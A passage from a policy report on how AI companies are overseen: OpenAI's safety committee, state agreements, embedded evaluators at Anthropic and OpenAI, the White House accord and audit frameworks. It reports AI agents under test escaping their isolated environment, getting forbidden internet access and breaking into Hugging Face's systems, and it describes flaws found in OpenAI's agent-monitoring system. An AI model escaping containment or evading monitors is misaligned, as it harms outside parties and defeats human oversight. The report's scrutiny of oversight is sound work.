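If it did question them, it might want technical help. The agreement lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions that require 21 days' notice from the Foundation. These include a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Foundation's shareholder rights and a move of either headquarters out of California. They do not include routine decisions that a model is safe to release. The nuclear regulator could send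 its own inspectors to Millstone to check the monitor's work, but California would have to find the money and the people to do the same at OpenAI.

The agreement has some force because either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But it sets no penalty for a breach, so a court would have to decide on a remedy.

Delaware's terms are almost the same as California's. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the mission-only rule, the power to halt releases, the observer chair and the second director. Not For Private Gain compared the two states' documents and found that nearly every California clause has a Delaware counterpart, and that only California secured commitments about where OpenAI keeps its headquarters. Delaware's legal position differs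 because its attorney general represents a Delaware charity's intended beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity, and Delaware law defines the directors' duties. If California settled a dispute on weak terms, Delaware could still act.

### Two formal delays

Soon after the agreement, Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could request delays to a release until the company met certain conditions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

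The committee's requests for delays became public through Musk's lawsuit. Testifying at the trial in May 2026, Kolter said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for information or data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee is independent in practice. He was describing specific decisions under oath, and a committee that existed only for show would have had little reason to delay a product. But he did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, and the delays may have happened before the agreement.

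Knowing how many releases the committee has reviewed would also help. In the invented example, the safety team objects to 10% of launches if it is insulated and 2% if management has captured it, and the outsider initially thinks each equally likely. Two objections in *n* launches multiply the odds that the team is insulated by 5² × (0.90/0.98)^(*n* − 2). If the team reviewed ten launches, her belief that it is insulated should rise from 50% to about 93%. With 30 launches, her belief should be about 70%, and with 60, about 15%. Counting the informal delays would raise all of these figures, but Kolter didn't say how many there were. OpenAI could publish the number of releases reviewed and the number of informal delays without revealing anything about its models.

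The lack of pushback is harder to interpret, because managers would accept the committee's requests if they respected it, but also if they lost nothing by waiting. Accepting a two-month delay while a competitor launched a rival product would be much stronger evidence of respect than accepting a three-day delay. Kolter said "requested", although the agreement lets the committee *require* a delay, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen what happens when the company refuses.

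### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the weeks before, OpenAI staff had made several safety decisions, including how closely to supervise the tests and whether to stop them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant the agents' behaviour was. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained to Altman that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let the evaluations continue each time (Casar, 2026). OpenAI acknowledged in its technical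 report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has described only what the committee did after the attack. When it disclosed its involvement, OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing the company's review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new controls and their effects. OpenAI later said it would go through the results with the committee. In September, Not For Private Gain still did not know whether the committee had any part in the earlier decisions or had heard about the earlier escapes.

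The committee probably had not heard about the warnings in May if the leaders running the response in July had not grasped them. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped, because a warning has to reach the directors first. Congressional investigators found a similar gap at Boeing. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since agreed to admit four outside evaluators, who might help as a second source.

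A board committee cannot supervise every test, and blaming part-time directors for missing one alert would be unfair. A fairer question is whether they had already required staff to report an escaped model to them, and how quickly. OpenAI could answer that without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

The attack also raised doubts about the committee's authority. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so the power to halt a release was of no use. The agreement does give the committee oversight of "model development and deployment", which should include testing, but only the unpublished contract would show whether a dangerous test needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's internal rules also focus on release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. Casar asked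 what level OpenAI had assigned to the models involved, who had decided and when. He wrote in September that the company had not answered.

OpenAI did slow down afterwards, despite being in a competitive market. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity", and that by mid-August it had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. But OpenAI's statement describes staff briefing the committee about the controls, not the committee ordering them. The steps are therefore stronger evidence about how the company behaved after a public embarrassment than about the committee.

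### California sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said when he accepted the restructuring that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI, blaming the attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

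The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards.

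Bonta sued both the company and the Foundation, which was supposed to restrain it. The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, perhaps because those claims are easier to prove. To show that directors had broken the mission-only rule, the state would need evidence of what they were thinking about. But it can compare a statement that OpenAI monitors its tests with what the company did. The judge in the Standard & Poor's case made the same point about that company's policies.

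The suit also gives reason to doubt that the private meetings keep the state well informed. Under the agreement, the state is to receive "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. Bonta's office resorted to subpoenas, and alleges that OpenAI answered them with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. Even if the state's account is one-sided, its officials evidently did not think they had learned enough from the regular meetings. The lawsuit might bring out the committee's records, as Musk's lawsuit led to Kolter's testimony.

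### Whether dissent reaches the committee

The Safety Advisory Group is below the committee and is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision.

Suppose five advisers think a model is ready, two think it is dangerous, and management accepts the majority's recommendation. There would be no override for the committee to notice. The committee would learn much more if it also received the two objections in the advisers' own words.

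No public commitment guarantees that the Safety and Security Committee would see dissents from OpenAI's advisers. The California agreement does not require OpenAI to record those dissents or pass them on. OpenAI's overview of its *Preparedness Framework* covers who recommends, decides and oversees, but not what happens to a minority view. The committee may already see dissents in confidence, but an outsider has no basis for relying on that.

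OpenAI is rewriting its procedures, so it could easily add the requirement. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it should have to document its safety reasoning before it continues any major training run of the kind that preceded the attack. It was still working on the framework for this. The framework could require staff to attach every unresolved objection to the document and send both to the committee.

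People would still have to feel safe enough to object. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and the advisory group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that staff had previously been able to disagree openly, but the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had believed their contacts with outside researchers were part of their jobs.

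This is one side of a dispute about confidentiality, and a company that holds dangerous technology has good reasons to control what information gets out. The three do not claim that OpenAI fired them for opposing a release. But being unsure what they could be fired for is enough to make remaining staff more cautious, even if they do not think the dismissals were retaliation.

The committee could investigate this without a new rule. The Foundation makes the final decision about what support it reasonably needs from the company, so it could ask for a few staff who report only to Kolter and Christiano. These staff could attend the advisory group's meetings, record who disagreed and why, and speak to safety employees who leave.

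## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee learns about the company's models mostly from the company's own staff. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These embedded evaluators can study unreleased models, training records and other unpublished material.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed on 12 September that every frontier developer give outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could report incidents and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay in which he proposed this. Sam Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

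The companies and the evaluators still had to agree on terms. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what the evaluators published, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

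Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, including Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, mainly from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

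| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes in | Six METR employees | Transluce employees approved by OpenAI |
| For how long | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | A handful of models, selected alignment evaluations, transcripts of past runs and safety case documents |
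| Who sets the scope | METR controls its methods and criteria | The two agree on it, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrow categories of information | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

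### METR's place at Anthropic

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and the company's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much from a report, it can say so publicly without revealing what is missing.

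In return, the six must keep secrets, even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This arrangement gives METR much wider access than DeepMind's health reviewers had without a secrecy agreement, and METR can still publish its conclusions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. NDTV describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Starting small with an unfamiliar partner is sensible, but an evaluator who hopes for better terms also has a reason to please Anthropic.

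METR accepts no fees for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably survive financially without Anthropic's goodwill. But if it lost that goodwill, it would also lose access to Anthropic's models, and its reports would be much less useful.

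Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially, which will be hard to achieve if much of its investment goes to Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The Gujarat trial suggests taking both the choice of evaluator and the payment away from the company, but Anthropic has kept control of both.

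Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote this a month before the terms came out, and METR's freedom to publish partly addresses the criticism, because expelling an evaluator that had just published bad news would embarrass Anthropic. But embarrassment is the main deterrent, since no regulator ordered the arrangement and no law gives METR a right to stay.

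### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI gave each of its four evaluators a separate task. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

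The fourth, Goodfire, analyses the internal workings of models, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public should not count the company as a monitor.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.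 It also acknowledged in its own footnote that METR's alignment assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI can delay reports as well as redact them. Its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that an attacker could use, but harder to justify for a finding about how managers made a decision.

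The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters more. If Transluce found alarming behaviour in an unreleased prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

It could also tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. This is an improvement for a committee that probably did not hear the early warnings before that attack. The committee now has at least one source whose career does not depend on OpenAI's managers, though only for six weeks and on one subject.

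Apollo can publish something an employee has told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule may do little harm when the claim is technical, since Apollo can often test the model itself. It would do much more harm if an engineer said that her manager had told her to drop an objection, because Apollo usually couldn't establish that without the company's help.

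OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, and if another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI has responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people, Boise State Public Radio reports. Workers at Millstone could bring a safety concern to the monitor in confidence, but if an OpenAI employee contacted Apollo to complain about her managers, the company would probably find out.

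The terms are still better than in an earlier pilot, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. In the pilot, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents but could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

OpenAI's pilots end on fixed dates, so the company can end an evaluator's access by not arranging another pilot, without having to expel anyone. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company it is judging, although it stands to gain access rather than fees.

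### A conclusion without its evidence

METR had not published anything from its embedded work at Anthropic by early December, but an earlier project gives some idea of what to expect. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data on unreleased models and interviews with employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

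Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported disagreement and uncertainty within its own team, which few companies do about their safety decisions.

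Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it also gives Anthropic the strongest grounds to withhold the most important evidence about the danger.

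METR still told the public something about the speed-up from AI that Anthropic had not. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in a fuller, private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

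METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A monitor that only wanted to please Anthropic would have left this out. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the private version of the report and not suppressing the comparison.

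Readers have to trust METR about the rest, unless Anthropic lets a second evaluator read the same unredacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. This second review would not reveal any more of Anthropic's secrets to the public.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider, so the regulator sends people in to learn about them. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

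The biggest difference is that a bank cannot refuse to be examined. American law lets federal examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The bank does not choose the examiners and cannot send them away. If they find a dangerous practice, their agency can order the bank to stop, whereas METR can only ask Anthropic to stop and make that request public.

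Banks do pay for much of this supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees it charges them. But the agency sets the fees, so a bank can't save money by finding a more lenient examiner. A compulsory levy on frontier developers could fund evaluators in the same way.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that Anthropic's customers can read its conclusions, even if much of the evidence is missing. Examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, so depositors cannot read them.

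Legal powers have not stopped examiners from growing too close to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and staff who were afraid to speak up, and some of his interviewees talked about regulatory capture. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her over her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without a trial. She had secretly recorded many meetings, and in the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, some supervisors seemed reluctant to confront the bank.

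Beim's interviews and one examiner's recordings cannot show how common it was for examiners to defer to bankers, or whether working inside the banks caused it, since examiners who worked elsewhere could defer too. But Congress took the danger seriously enough to pass a law in 2004 that makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have overseen.

In a passage Gyges quotes, METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that the accounting profession would generally consider an accountant conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. In a field this small, excluding everyone with friends at Anthropic might exclude most of the people who understand its models. METR could still publish the ties of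 the six people it sent and replace some of them every year.

The secrecy rules may increase the risk that evaluators grow too close to the staff they evaluate. METR's six evaluators can discuss their work freely with Anthropic's staff, but not with most of their METR colleagues. After a few months, Anthropic's staff may understand an evaluator's problems better than her own colleagues do. According to The Indian Express, the companies and evaluators also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator who has seen only one company can't compare it with others.

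Six people are also very few. A Senate investigation found that about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and still failed to notice that the bank had left a portfolio out of its regular reports. The portfolio lost more than $6 billion. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers' (Mother Jones). Embedded evaluators will probably have to do the same, and will then need to check a sample of the agents' work by hand.

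### What Anthropic promises about its own staff

Anthropic had made several commitments to independence before it admitted any evaluators. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors, eventually a majority. Outsiders can check who sits on the board and which directors the trustees appointed. This should become easier if Anthropic sells shares to the public, as it was preparing to do in November 2026, because a listed company has to disclose its directors and its shareholders' voting rights.

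It is much harder to check whether the trustees choose directors who would resist commercial pressure. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Another commitment concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable. The October 2024 version made one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out the policy and approving decisions about training and releasing models. The first two officers, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, which gave them enough standing to stop a launch. But a co-founder is hardly insulated from the company's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell from the title how the officer weighs them.

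In the same version, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches to the officer, and a route to the board if the report was about the officer. It also promised to protect staff from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. A former employee can check the last promise by reading her own contract, and can publish what she finds. The others are nearly impossible to check from outside. Anthropic could report each year how many breaches staff alleged, how many it confirmed and how long each case took, as the nuclear regulator did for Millstone.

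The 2024 policy did not require Anthropic to disclose disagreements among the staff who judged a model, but the company has sometimes done so. In October 2025 it published a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, along with critical reviews by METR and by an internal team assigned to test the report's reasoning. These reviews are close to recorded dissent, though Anthropic chose when to publish them and can choose differently next time. Anthropic has also revised the policy since 2024, as the policy's terms allow, so a commitment in one version may not last.

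### Who looks at pressure on safety staff

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out what a rigorous outside check on an AI company would involve and define four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best of what evaluators were doing when the paper appeared in January 2026. At Level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

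METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to Level 2, at least on access. OpenAI's pilots give evaluators more non-public information than most had before, but each examines only one part of the company's work. Even the four together leave gaps. The paper's list of what auditors should see includes governance records, staff interviews and the allocation of computing power. An auditor with records of that allocation could have established how much of the promised 20% OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

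Both companies fall further short on independence. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, but both companies choose their evaluators and give different organisations different terms. The paper also proposes a body that would inspect the auditors and could take away their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, but no such body exists for AI.

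Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors. They have an interest in a larger role for auditors, so the standard they helped describe is not entirely impartial. It is also stronger than the arrangements all three organisations accepted at OpenAI.

The paper recommends regular, deep assessments of governance and safety culture, but none of OpenAI's four pilots focuses on either. They test whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch it. An evaluator could answer both questions thoroughly without learning that a safety engineer had lost her bonus for delaying a launch. This emphasis on models is understandable, because a dangerous model can do harm however well its developers treat each other. But the evaluators leave after weeks or months, and the company then depends on its own staff to object.

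Anthropic's terms allow more of such an assessment. METR may publish findings about the company's practices, and Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to follow decisions about how it builds and deploys models and to speak directly to employees. METR could therefore ask everyone who reviews models whether they have ever withheld an objection, and what happened to the people who raised one. If it repeated the questions every six months and published the totals, outsiders could see whether the answers changed, as they could at Millstone. OpenAI would first have to let its employees speak to an evaluator without the company's knowledge.

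## The White House accord and the laws on AI companies' safety statements

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to allow embedded evaluators. On 29 September 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, both companies made a broader promise. Their executives joined those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls AI "super intelligence".

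The accord is about a page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team: employees check that the controls work and that problems get fixed.
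- An outside auditor: an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
- A board committee: an "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements. The National Law Review describes the principle behind them as being that management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work.

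### What the text leaves open

The internal team reports to the board committee, so a manager would find it harder to hide a bad finding. But the accord does not specify who appoints the head of the team, sets her pay or can dismiss her. It also makes the team responsible both for making sure faults are repaired and for reporting whether they have been, so the team has a reason to report that a fault has been repaired even if it hasn't.

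Under the accord, each company can choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced many false readings in Gujarat. The National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, includes no test of their independence, and does not require anyone to publish the auditors' reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord prescribes no common testing method.

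The accord does not define "independent committee" either. Under American stock exchange rules, a director is independent, roughly, if she does not work for the company or do significant business with it. Such a director can still own the company's shares, so she may gain from a launch that the auditor thinks is premature.

None of the four layers has the power to stop a launch. The committee must make sure problems get fixed, but the accord does not say whether the launch must wait until they are.

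### The deadlines

CNA (2026) reported that the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. They have until 31 December to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

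An auditor hired in December may therefore have no minimum standard to test against until the end of January. After that, the auditor may be testing the company against a standard the company wrote.

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal weight, according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators, so the deadlines may have more effect on the other four companies.

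### Arguments over self-policing

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. The National Law Review defends this approach in more detail, arguing that because AI changes so quickly, a rule about how to build a model could soon be obsolete, while a rule requiring independent tests of the company's controls would last longer. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

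Critics doubt that companies will police themselves against their own interests. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI models and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes both.

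David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", Eastland reports. He has a point about some of the work, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe enough. But an auditor can still answer simpler questions, such as whether the company ran the tests its own policy calls for and who approved the release.

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's White House, including a promise to test their models internally and externally. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Outsiders had no way to make them answer, though declining to comment does not mean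 that a company dropped the commitments. Trump's accord has the advantage of including dates, which make a failure easier to notice.

### Where the six companies started

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already examined what all six companies promised in writing. A frontier safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" scored lower than "we will".

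Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its peers would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and companies could have reached 75% by adopting commitments their peers had already made. The table shows how the accord's signatories scored on governance as a whole and on two parts of it that correspond roughly to the accord's second and fourth layers.

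| | Risk governance overall | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |

OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic scored low on this criterion because its framework named no risk committee, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust earned it 75% on a separate criterion.

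Promises of external review were more common but often narrow. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, at 90%, for committing to annual outside audits. Anthropic scored 75% for a review about once a year, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that remit could confirm that the right people had signed a risk assessment but could not judge whether the assessment was sound. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they had promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

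The scores measure documents, so a company's practices may be better or worse than its score suggests. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the published test results that its framework had promised. A company behind the frontier may also find it easy to promise a lot, because nothing tests the promise. SaferAI, the group that ran the study, disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework. Some of the scores are out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that the study assessed.

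Revisions can also make a framework vaguer and so harder to break. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, and the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". An investigator could have asked whether a named council had met and what it decided, but almost any meeting could count as the appropriate function.

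### What internal audit would need

The accord's second layer resembles an internal audit department, which tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, so that managers do not evaluate the controls they run. Companies have had such departments since the 1930s, and they are now standard in banks and listed companies.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how internal auditors could examine the model itself, the systems around it (such as security and monitoring) or the company's governance, including who approves a release and who can override an objection. Governance audits cost the least because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, and their findings stay accurate the longest because lines of authority change slowly. But governance that is sound on paper can hide a technical failure.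 Before hackers stole its data in 2017, the credit reporting company Equifax had documented its security risks but left a known flaw unpatched.

To check whether people follow the written rules, the auditors need to interview staff and read records of past incidents. They may also need technical material such as logs and test results, which a thief would value. The paper suggests showing auditors the most sensitive items for a limited time, on monitored systems. If the company still withholds evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not check.

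Staffing involves a similar compromise. Employees know the company and can review confidential information without it leaving the premises, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own company impartially. An outside firm seems more independent, though it may hope to sell the company consulting. The paper favours a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists when she needs them. It also describes how established audit departments protect their independence by having auditors report directly to the board, work apart from both the product and safety teams, and receive no pay tied to launches. Someone who moves from a safety team should wait before auditing controls she helped design.

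Auditors usually review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between audits. For urgent cases, such as a company launching a model without a required safety sign-off, they suggest an unscheduled review lasting six to eight weeks. This would give directors a reliable account of an override, but only after customers had started using the model. The directors would also have no duty to make the account public.

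### California's SB 53

California turned some of these voluntary promises into legal duties. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. The act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

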